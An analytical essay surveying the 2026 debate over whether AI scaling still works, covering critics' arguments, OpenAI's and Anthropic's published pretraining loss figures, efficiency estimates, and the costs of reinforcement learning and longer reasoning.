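Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, believes that scaling language models will never be enough for human-level AI. He wants systems that predict an abstract summary of what they observe, instead of the next word or pixel, and that learn from the results of their own actions. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, published in July 2026, illustrates the underlying complaint by comparing how a person and a machine learn to drive. Its author learned in about 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles and still sometimes drives in circles for no apparent reason.

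Sutskever and LeCun mainly doubt how far scaling can go, and their arguments don't depend on progress having stalled. A model can learn inefficiently and still improve steadily as its developer adds compute. The article finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon and notes that language models might reach human-level AI before any alternative is ready. Both men have founded companies, Safe Superintelligence and AMI Labs, that would benefit if investors came to share their doubts. That interest doesn't make their criticism wrong, and steady progress in language models wouldn't refute it either, at least until those models reached human level.

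The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made claims that are easier to test. In an early post, he argued that the world might not have enough compute for scaling to succeed. He cited an estimate, from a manuscript he was contributing to, that mastering one large benchmark would take more than a quarter of the electricity the US consumes in a year. He also argued that scale might not improve performance on some important tasks, such as understanding what a speaker implies.

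Forecasts of this kind can easily go wrong because the compute needed for a given result keeps falling. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) studied more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a task needs an eighth as much compute after two years. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months, but even a 22-month halving time would badly distort a forecast that assumed methods stayed fixed for several years.

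Dubach reports in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Marcus has more recently contrasted the obvious leaps from GPT-1 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which Marcus considers marginal and visible only through careful measurement. This comparison is seriously flawed as evidence about pure scaling, because each earlier generation used about 100 times more compute than the last, and GPT-5 did not. If GPT-5 was a disappointment, it resulted mainly from a change in OpenAI's method.

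The most recent sceptical assessment is the November 2026 report from AI100, a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to review the field every five years. According to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but says that new high-quality data is running short and that compute for frontier models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

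A shortage of data and the cost of compute might make labs unable or unwilling to continue, but a scaling law could still hold. The shortage of data is real, but Epoch AI's projections leave its timing unclear. Whether compute costs too much depends on what customers will pay for the resulting models. Giving models more time to reason also takes compute, so the panel is partly predicting a different kind of scaling.

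### Small new models against large old ones

Sara Hooker, a member of the AI100 panel, offers the most detailed evidence in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025). She points out that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and that Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with less than 5% of its parameters. Two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models, show the same pattern. She attributes much of the progress to techniques that need little training compute, such as instruction tuning and distillation. She also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only the loss and often fail to predict performance on actual tasks.

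Hooker has a financial interest in this dispute. Fortune (2026) describes her start-up, Adaption Labs, as a significant bet against the industry's belief in scaling. But she had already asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024).

Her examples vary both model size and date. Suppose a small model scores 40 on a test in 2023 and a large one scores 60, and better methods raise these scores to 65 and 80 by 2025. The new small model beats the old large one, even though the large model leads by 20 points in 2023 and 15 in 2025. Measuring the returns to size requires comparing models from the same period.

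Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with thousands of leaderboard models and more than 2,000 others they tested themselves. They estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given size and date, first for models with 13 billion parameters. They also estimated how strongly that score depends on size, where zero means that larger models have no advantage.

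| Test | Top score at 13 billion parameters, earliest date | Latest date | Effect of size, earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Lvl 5 (hard mathematics problems) | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro (mostly knowledge) | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

Small models improved greatly, as Hooker says, but size mattered more at the end of the period than at the beginning. In mathematics this is hard to see in the raw scores, because when a small model scores 94%, a larger one can score at most six points higher. On MMLU-Pro, large models kept a clear lead. The early estimates may understate the effect of size, since a test that nearly every model fails can't show much difference between them.

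The number of parameters is also a poor guide to training compute. Training Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens took roughly 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than training Chinchilla, a model nearly nine times its size. Falcon 180B has about 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B but took only about five times as much compute, based on its developer's figure of 3.5 trillion training tokens.

When Zhang and colleagues compared models by pretraining compute instead, the best scores on four of six tests, including MMLU-Pro, barely changed between successive periods up to March 2025. Small models probably improved on those tests largely because developers trained them on far more text. In mathematics, the best scores for a given amount of compute kept rising, so methods had improved. Among the newest models, however, those gains were mainly at high compute.

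Hooker's comparison is therefore good evidence that a large parameter count doesn't guarantee a good model, but poor evidence of low returns to scale. Zhang and colleagues support her on one point, finding that base models with more pretraining compute often scored lower than those with less. The relationship between compute and scores became regular only for the best models after post-training.

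### Google's reply with Gemini 3

The strongest claim against a stall in this period came in November 2025, when Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, credited Gemini 3's gains to better pretraining and post-training. He described the improvement over Gemini 2.5 as the largest Google had seen and said there were no walls in sight. Google was promoting a new product, and he didn't say how much each kind of training had contributed.

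Tunguz (2025), a venture capitalist, concluded in *The Scaling Wall Was A Mirage* that Gemini 3 proved the scaling laws were intact. He also wrote that Gemini 3 had the same number of parameters as Gemini 2.5, about one trillion. If so, the gains can't have come from a larger model, and better data or methods are at least as likely a cause as more compute. Gemini 3 is then evidence that pretraining could still improve, but not that pure scaling still worked. Tunguz also cited Nvidia's record sales, but these only show that companies were still buying chips, many of which they use to run finished models.

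Loss figures would have been better evidence than either launch-day statements or anonymous disappointment, and OpenAI published some in 2026.

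## What pretraining loss shows in 2026 and what lowered it

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Labs rarely release such figures, because they show competitors how far along a company is. Pachocki wanted labs to agree on limits to development, defined partly by loss, and to cross each limit only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. The figures show that OpenAI's loss hardly moved between early 2023 and late 2025, then fell quickly in 2026. Pure scaling probably caused only a small part of that fall.

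### The published figures

The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI measures the base models, so post-training doesn't affect the result. Pachocki's text gives only rounded values, including about 0.76 for the model that began to resolve open problems in mathematics.

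More exact values appeared two weeks later, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan was also the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. The three-decimal values below come from a Chinese news report on his reply, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Average probability per token |
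|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 46.7% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48.1% |

The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that came next. An increase from 40% to 47% compounds over a passage. For a line of code 20 tokens long, GPT-6.2 Astra gives the correct line about 20 times the probability that GPT-4 does.

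Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that the chart also shows GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, although OpenAI released it almost three years later. He adds that the loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5.

OpenAI links particular losses to particular abilities. GPT-4, for example, could use chain-of-thought reasoning productively, and models with a loss below 0.8 showed striking new skills in cybersecurity and mathematics. This doesn't show that the lower loss produced the skills, since models were improving in many ways at once, as thezvi points out. Google DeepMind researchers also caution that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, PYMNTS reports.

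### Why the loss stayed flat for almost three years

The models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 were not all separate attempts to improve the base model, so the flat stretch in their loss does not by itself show a plateau in pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, and o3's is almost identical, as would be expected if OpenAI had made its reasoning models by applying new post-training to an existing base model or a similar one. Anthropic's figures are also flat across Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which all have a loss of 0.279.

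GPT-4.5 is the exception, and the best evidence in the chart that scaling paused rather than failed. OpenAI trained it with about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, by the outside estimate given earlier, and its loss was clearly lower than that of the models released just before and after it. Loss rose again when OpenAI returned to cheaper base models. If larger pretraining runs had stopped lowering loss, GPT-4.5's loss should have been about the same as that of the models released around it.

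The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, however, was smaller than the published Chinchilla formula predicts for ten times the compute. Under that formula, a tenfold increase removes about 29% of the loss above the floor. Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code, but it can't be higher than 0.732, which the unreleased model has already reached. GPT-4 was therefore at least 0.178 above the floor, and a tenfold increase should have lowered its loss by at least 0.05. The actual difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 was about 0.034.

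This doesn't prove that GPT-4.5 fell short of a scaling law. Hoffmann's team fitted their formula to general text, and the loss on code may fall at a different rate. Later models may also have low losses because their training data suits the test better, in which case a model trained on GPT-4's data could not have reached 0.732 with any amount of compute. OpenAI's own forecast for GPT-4.5 would be a much better comparison, but the company hasn't published one.

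Epoch AI's explanation for the pause was that OpenAI got more from using its limited training compute on reasoning. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, suggests a less flattering explanation: OpenAI tried for two years to scale up pretraining and failed, then solved its problems around March 2026. It could then apply two years of accumulated research and use computing capacity that it had been unable to exploit. gw isn't certain of this, but thinks it should be the default explanation until a better one is found. Even in this account, the failure was in OpenAI's execution. Scaling laws could have held throughout, because they only describe training runs that work.

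### How fast the loss has fallen since

METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, analysed the series two days after its release. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased model, so the acceleration doesn't depend on it.

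The figure of 7.1 is much less certain than it looks because it comes from dividing by the earlier slope, which is so small that a slight change in it changes the ratio a lot. A straight line also fits the earlier years poorly, since the loss dropped by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then barely moved. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

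If the new rate continued, OpenAI's pretraining loss would fall from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to 0.70 in about five months. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. But the steep part of the trend covers only nine months and a handful of models, which is too little for a confident forecast.

The faster fall in loss also doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times faster. The forum essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly. METR checked two indices that combine many benchmark results, Epoch AI's and its own, and found no similar acceleration in either when the loss began to fall faster.

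Techkoll reports that three METR researchers proposed an explanation in December. They think models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they turn additional output into better answers. Progress in using longer output can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. If OpenAI relied mainly on such progress before 2026 and more on better base models afterwards, its scores could have risen steadily through both periods. The researchers present this only as a possibility, in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its formal reports.

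### Could the acceleration be an artifact?

Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it, according to thezvi, who considers this possible but unlikely. One possible cause is the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, which OpenAI changed starting with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the test code into 5% fewer tokens, the same total uncertainty is divided among fewer tokens, so a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score 0.958 instead of 0.91.

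If OpenAI didn't correct for the change of tokenizer, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by more than the chart shows, and the flat stretch is partly an artifact of that change. The change can't explain the steep fall, because OpenAI made it in 2024. Another change of tokenizer in 2026 could explain the fall, but there is no sign of one.

OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out set is small. This makes any one model's loss less certain, but every model predicts the same code, so an unusually easy or difficult sample would shift all the losses in the same direction. Chance is unlikely to produce a fall of more than 0.1 across several successive models.

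A more serious problem is that the set contains only code. Training on more code would lower this loss even if the model didn't get better at anything else. Raschka, who sees the chart as confirmation that pretraining has not plateaued, mentions the share of code in the training mix as something labs can tune for further gains. OpenAI concedes that code loss is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models were trained on. It says it chose the company codebase because its researchers now rely on that measurement most. The snapshot might also include code written by earlier OpenAI models, which could be unusually easy for later ones to predict.

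Results from other companies are the best check on these possibilities. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's dataset, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a loss of 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, said this was in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. MAI-2 uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so the losses are comparable. At the rate METR measured, 0.819 is about four and a half months behind GPT-6.2 Astra. The result shows that a second company could reach a loss well below GPT-4.5's, but one model isn't enough to tell how fast Microsoft's loss has been falling.

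Anthropic's series does show a trend, with loss falling from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, where it stayed until at least February 2025. Claude Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, Fable 5.2 reached 0.237, and an unreleased model reached 0.225 in November. Anthropic uses different test data, so these losses can't be compared with OpenAI's.

METR concludes that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, possibly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. Two companies with different test sets are unlikely to have made the same measurement error in the same year, so I would not dismiss the acceleration as an artifact. But the weaker change at Anthropic suggests that OpenAI's sevenfold figure partly reflects how slowly its loss fell before 2026. Comparable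 figures from Google would help, and Suleyman proposes that labs with different tokenizers report bits per byte.

Such figures may become less trustworthy if labs adopt Pachocki's proposed limit on loss. Kaplan argues that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how the learning rate decays at the end of pretraining. The finished product would be just as good after reinforcement learning, and customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. A future plateau in reported loss could then be a response to the limit.

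### How much of the fall is pure scaling

OpenAI's chart has dates on its horizontal axis. Raschka would like to see the same plot against training compute. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether the improvement came from larger training runs or better ones. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to "long term research and compute investments" and a smaller part to automation. Because it groups research with compute, its explanation doesn't show how much came from scaling.

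From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.034 with about ten times the compute. It fell by another 0.115, or 3.4 times as much, between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If each further tenfold increase in compute lowered loss by another 0.034, compute alone would have had to grow by roughly 2,000-fold or more to produce that second fall, and by even more with diminishing returns. If the change of tokenizer hid half of GPT-4.5's improvement, the required increase would still be about 50-fold.

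OpenAI can't plausibly have increased its training runs that much in 21 months. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the company's spending on compute has been tripling each year, which implies about sevenfold growth over the period. Spending is an imperfect guide to the size of one run, since chips get cheaper and a company can devote a larger share of them to pretraining. The estimate also rests on a single pair of models. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that better data and methods account for most of the improvement.

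Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that many took far less, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* also reports. The estimates given earlier put GPT-4.5 at roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so these newer models probably used less than half as much. According to Kaplan, better algorithms have contributed so much in recent years that a model's total training compute is now a far worse guide to its capabilities than its loss is.

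Anthropic has a reason to publicise this, because it wants regulators to lower the threshold for safety rules from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP and its figures support the change. A total for one training run also leaves out the compute a lab uses to run experiments and generate synthetic data. Kaplan says that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research. More chips can therefore lead to a better model without a larger final run, because researchers can use them to find improvements, though this isn't pure scaling.

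### Estimates of progress in efficiency

Researchers usually measure better pretraining by asking how much less compute it takes to reach a fixed result. Three estimates cover different periods and kinds of improvement:

| Estimate | Period | What could improve | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012 to 2023 | Pretraining algorithms | 2.8 times |
| Patel and Han | 2019 to 2025 | Public datasets and model recipes | 1.9 times |
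| NanoGPT speedrun | May 2024 to March 2026 | Training methods and code | 6.5 times |

The first figure restates the eight-month halving time from Ho and colleagues as a yearly gain. Their confidence interval for that gain runs from about 1.5 to 64 times. They also concluded that growth in compute contributed more than better algorithms over those years. Pure scaling therefore probably accounted for the larger share of progress up to 2023, which makes the 2026 pattern a real change.

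The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small, 124-million-parameter model to a set loss as quickly as possible on one machine with eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and March 2026, the record became 31 times faster, according to a summary of METR's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*. The contest measures time, so some of the gain comes from code that uses the chips better without reducing the FLOP count. The record includes only ideas that worked, and methods that help a model this small may not help a frontier model.

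Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (the network design and training procedure) and a public dataset. The earliest combination was close to GPT-2. The latest recipe was OLMo-2, and the latest dataset was Ultra-FineWeb, which consists of web pages filtered by a classifier trained to pick out useful text. They then trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

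Comparing the models by loss would have favored any model trained on text resembling the test text, so the study used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. It repeated runs with different random starting points to reduce noise. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave the same performance with a twelfth of the compute, while the newer recipes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44 over six years.

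The 2019 dataset had about 9 billion tokens, enough for a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, which needs about 6 billion at 20 tokens per parameter. The advantage of the newer datasets therefore came mainly from the quality of the text and not from pure scaling, at least for models trained near that ratio.

Applying this division to OpenAI's models is risky. The largest of Patel and Han's runs used about a sixty-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute. They point out that small models have little capacity and gain a lot from careful selection, while a large model may do better with more text of lower quality. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large training run would have to repeat it many times. Some newer filters also select text that improves benchmark results, which could make the data look better on benchmarks than on a measure like OpenAI's code loss.

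Small training runs also fail to show much of the value of work on models. Patel and Han argue that the main achievement of this work was to make enormous training runs possible, by preventing numerical failures and getting around limits on memory and communication between chips. These problems rarely arise in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP. If gw is right about OpenAI's two failed years, solving them allowed the company to use its compute, and no measure of efficiency at small scale would capture that. The gain in that case cannot be cleanly divided between methods and compute, since neither would have produced it alone.

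If better data remains the main source of gains, future progress depends heavily on whether synthetic text can add to the supply, which Patel and Han didn't test. It also depends on how much of the work AI can do. Patel and Han cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who observed that much of the past improvement in datasets came from experiments an automated researcher could run, such as training on different data and comparing the results. OpenAI says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models, and METR attributes most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Pachocki thinks a burst of AI-discovered advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027.

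## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as other uses of compute

After pretraining a language model, developers can also spend compute on more reinforcement learning or on letting the finished model reason longer before it answers. Either can raise benchmark scores without changing the base model's loss, and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, relied on both. Both have diminishing returns. A company pays for reinforcement learning once, but it pays for longer reasoning every time someone asks a question.

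### Learning from checked answers

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so the developer needs only problems and a way to check the answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems in this way. Each training step in their basic setup goes roughly as follows:

1. The model receives 48 problems and writes 16 attempts at each, with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning before the solution. If the reasoning runs too long, the software cuts it off and makes the model answer.
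2. A checker compares each final answer with the correct one and gives the attempt a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward for the problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
4. The algorithm changes the parameters to make the tokens in the positive attempts more likely and those in the negative attempts less likely.

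The checker doesn't examine the reasoning, so if a correct attempt includes a pointless detour, the algorithm reinforces the detour too. The model also learns nothing from a problem when all 16 attempts get the same reward, because none of them differs from the average. It therefore learns only from problems it solves some of the time, and a fixed set of problems becomes less useful as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed any problem the model had solved in at least 90% of its attempts.

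### S-curves and straight lines

Their study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. They describe the results with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts at held-out problems that succeed after training with compute C. R₀ is the share before training and A the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. Suppose, for illustration, that a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 61%, B is 2 and C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours:

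| GPU-hours | Success rate | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28.2% | |
| 2,000 | 40.5% | 12.3 points |
| 4,000 | 52.8% | 12.3 points |
| 8,000 | 58.6% | 5.8 points |
| 16,000 | 60.4% | 1.8 points |

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

But the ceiling depends on the method. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by computing the network's last layer at higher precision, although this change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in their final recipe. Allowing up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. A run that levels off may therefore have reached the limit of its recipe or its problem set, and a better recipe could still improve the model.

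*MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's technical report on a reasoning model, claims a different pattern, with log-linear gains over many thousands of training steps. This means that scores rise by about the same amount each time training is multiplied by a given factor. The model learned to reason without seeing examples of reasoning from other models, so the gains did not come from copying a stronger system. But a log-linear trend cannot continue indefinitely on any test with a maximum score. The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, so it can gain at most three more points there.

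Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two training runs and found the fits nearly indistinguishable, since the middle of an S-curve is almost straight. They then extended the runs to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, but the run that also included coding problems levelled off, and the straight line predicted scores that were too high. A good log-linear fit is therefore weak evidence that gains will continue much beyond the range it covers.

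The essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) argues that optimists about reinforcement learning rely on the prestige of pretraining's scaling laws, although reinforcement learning has no equally good public trend. Khatri's team had published a predictive curve two months earlier, but it covers only one recipe and held-out problems of the same kind as those in training. In Cheng's experiments, predictions were more reliable for mathematics than for coding and planning. The essay's criticism is still largely fair for predictions about general ability.

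### Spending more on each answer

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model write a longer chain of thought. Generating thirty times as many tokens takes roughly thirty times as much compute. The extra tokens let the model split a problem into steps, check its work and try another approach if the first one fails.

Another way is to run several attempts in parallel. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

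1 − (1 − p)^N

If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give more than 99%. The system then has to select the right answer. A formal proof checker or a good set of software tests can do this reliably. Without such a checker, the system might choose the most common answer. This works if the correct answer is more common than any particular wrong one. But if the model gives the right answer 5% of the time and the same wrong answer 20% of the time, more attempts make the system more likely to choose the wrong one.

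Reinforcement learning can reduce the number of problems a model solves when it has many parallel attempts. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, especially in mathematics, trained models usually solved more problems than their base models with one attempt, but fewer with 1,024. They attribute this to trained models using a narrower range of strategies. If training cuts the probability of the only strategy that works on a problem from 1% to 0.01%, the chance of finding it in 1,024 attempts falls from nearly 100% to about 10%.

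Reinforcement learning often just makes a model's existing abilities more dependable, but it can also extend what the model achieves even with many attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Across six benchmarks, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. But some of these strategies may not have been new, since a sample of 16 responses can miss strategies that the base model uses rarely.

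### What a straight line costs

Companies usually plot scores against inference compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step is a tenfold increase. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's launch chart for o1, 100 times more inference compute raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to about 80%. If the trend is a straight line on that scale, each tenfold increase adds about 30 percentage points.

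Suppose a model scores 20% when each answer costs one cent, 50% at ten cents and 80% at a dollar. The first 30-point gain adds 9 cents to the cost of an answer, and the second adds 90 cents. Another tenfold increase in cost would put the score at 110%, which is impossible, so this line must also flatten.

Toby Ord's Forethought essay *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that brute force can produce a similar line. A system that only makes more guesses also improves by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in guesses over the middle of its range. Ord suspects that o1 did better than brute force, but says OpenAI's chart offers little evidence either way.

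### Ord's argument

Ord thinks that most of the gains from reasoning models come from longer answers, and that progress of this kind is expensive and will slow down. He tested the first part on two Anthropic models in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reason at length, and Ord assumed that Anthropic had built it from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He drew a line through the newer model's scores at different answer lengths and read off what it would have scored with answers as short as the older model's. He credited the difference at that length to reinforcement learning and the rest of the gain to longer reasoning:

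| Test | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first test, the longest answers had about 30 times as many tokens and so cost about 30 times as much.

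The percentages depend on how Ord divides the gain. He measures the effect of reinforcement learning on short answers and credits everything else to length. But by his own account, reinforcement learning taught the model to use long answers productively. If the older model would have gained little from 30 times as many tokens, comparing the models at that length would show nearly the whole improvement coming from training. Ord's figures are therefore a good guide to how much of the gain customers must keep paying for, but not to what caused it. They also come from a single pair of models, and he calls extending the analysis to other companies an obvious next step.

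*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) adds that reinforcement learning itself brings poor returns. According to Epoch AI's summary of the calculation, OpenAI's chart shows o1's score rising from about 33% to about 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning, roughly half the gain expected from 100 times more inference compute. Matching that inference gain would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

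This number is very sensitive to the slope. If the approximate scores are taken literally, the slope is slightly more than half and the number falls to about 4,300. Epoch AI also objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and that the chart has few data points. Better methods could change the result even more. Khatri's recipe had more than twice the slope of an older one on comparable tests, though at a much smaller scale than o1, and doubling the slope would reduce Ord's 10,000 to 100. Ord's comparisons of later OpenAI models gave broadly consistent results, so he may be right about o1 and o3, but those comparisons can't establish how later methods scale.

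### How far the replies succeed

Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI compute, disputes Ord's premise that pretraining has stalled. He points out that GPT-4.5 was only a tenfold increase in compute, and that chips for a hundredfold increase were not due until 2028 to 2030. On this view, pretraining was limited by hardware, while the growth of reinforcement learning was a one-time catch-up from a very low base. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to Khatri's team. A developer in that position can scale up reinforcement learning only about 27-fold before it uses as much compute as pretraining.

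OpenAI's pretraining loss fell in 2026, which supports Nesov and is evidence against any claim that pretraining had stopped improving. The drop is weaker evidence against Ord's claim, which is only about adding more chips, because better data and methods probably caused most of it.

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research questions whether rising cost per task is a problem, since models may use more compute because they are doing larger tasks. Suppose a person would charge $100 for a one-hour task and $1,000 for a ten-hour one. If a model does the first for $5 and a newer model does the second for $50, the cost per task has risen tenfold but is still 5% of the human price. If the newer model instead costs $500, its cost has risen to 50% of the human price. Greenblatt counts only this second case as inference scaling,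 and further gains of the same kind would soon make the model uneconomic.

The distinction is sound, and it exposes a weakness in any argument based on total tokens. But Greenblatt illustrated it with invented data, and he only suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the cheaper kind. He also names a likely exception, the models that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad partly by using far more compute relative to human cost. A proper test would compare the growth in models' costs with the growth in the length of the tasks they complete. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord similarly complains that METR's well-known graphs of task length leave out the cost of doing the work.

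Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer answers useful, and that the hardest tasks are therefore expensive each time a model attempts them. But it disputes how long they will stay expensive. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 on a low setting needed about 5 million. Because its tokens were more expensive, the cost fell only about threefold, a rate of roughly fivefold a year.

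### Falling prices and rising bills

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on costs. The price of reaching a fixed score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. Over the same period, the price of running frontier models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. At those rates, if a record score costs $1,000 today, the same score would cost $100 to $200 a year from now, and running that year's best model would cost $3,000 to $18,000.

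Ord and Epoch AI are therefore each right about part of the cost. The best available result is getting more expensive, while matching last year's results costs much less. Gundlach and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish the price of each result, since a spending limit can determine the score.

Better AI methods explain only part of the fall in prices. To isolate that part, Gundlach's team looked only at open models, where competition should keep profit margins low, and removed the effect of cheaper chips. The remaining improvement was about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the estimate for GPQA Diamond as 3.22 times a year, with a wide 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75. Epoch AI warns that distilled models, which are cheap to run, do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle in general use. The price of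 equally useful work may therefore be falling more slowly than the price of a given benchmark score.

Prices per token have changed less at the frontier. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Greenblatt puts GPT-4 at roughly $30 per million output tokens and Anthropic's Mythos at about $50. If those figures are typical, most of the rise in the cost of a task comes from using more tokens.

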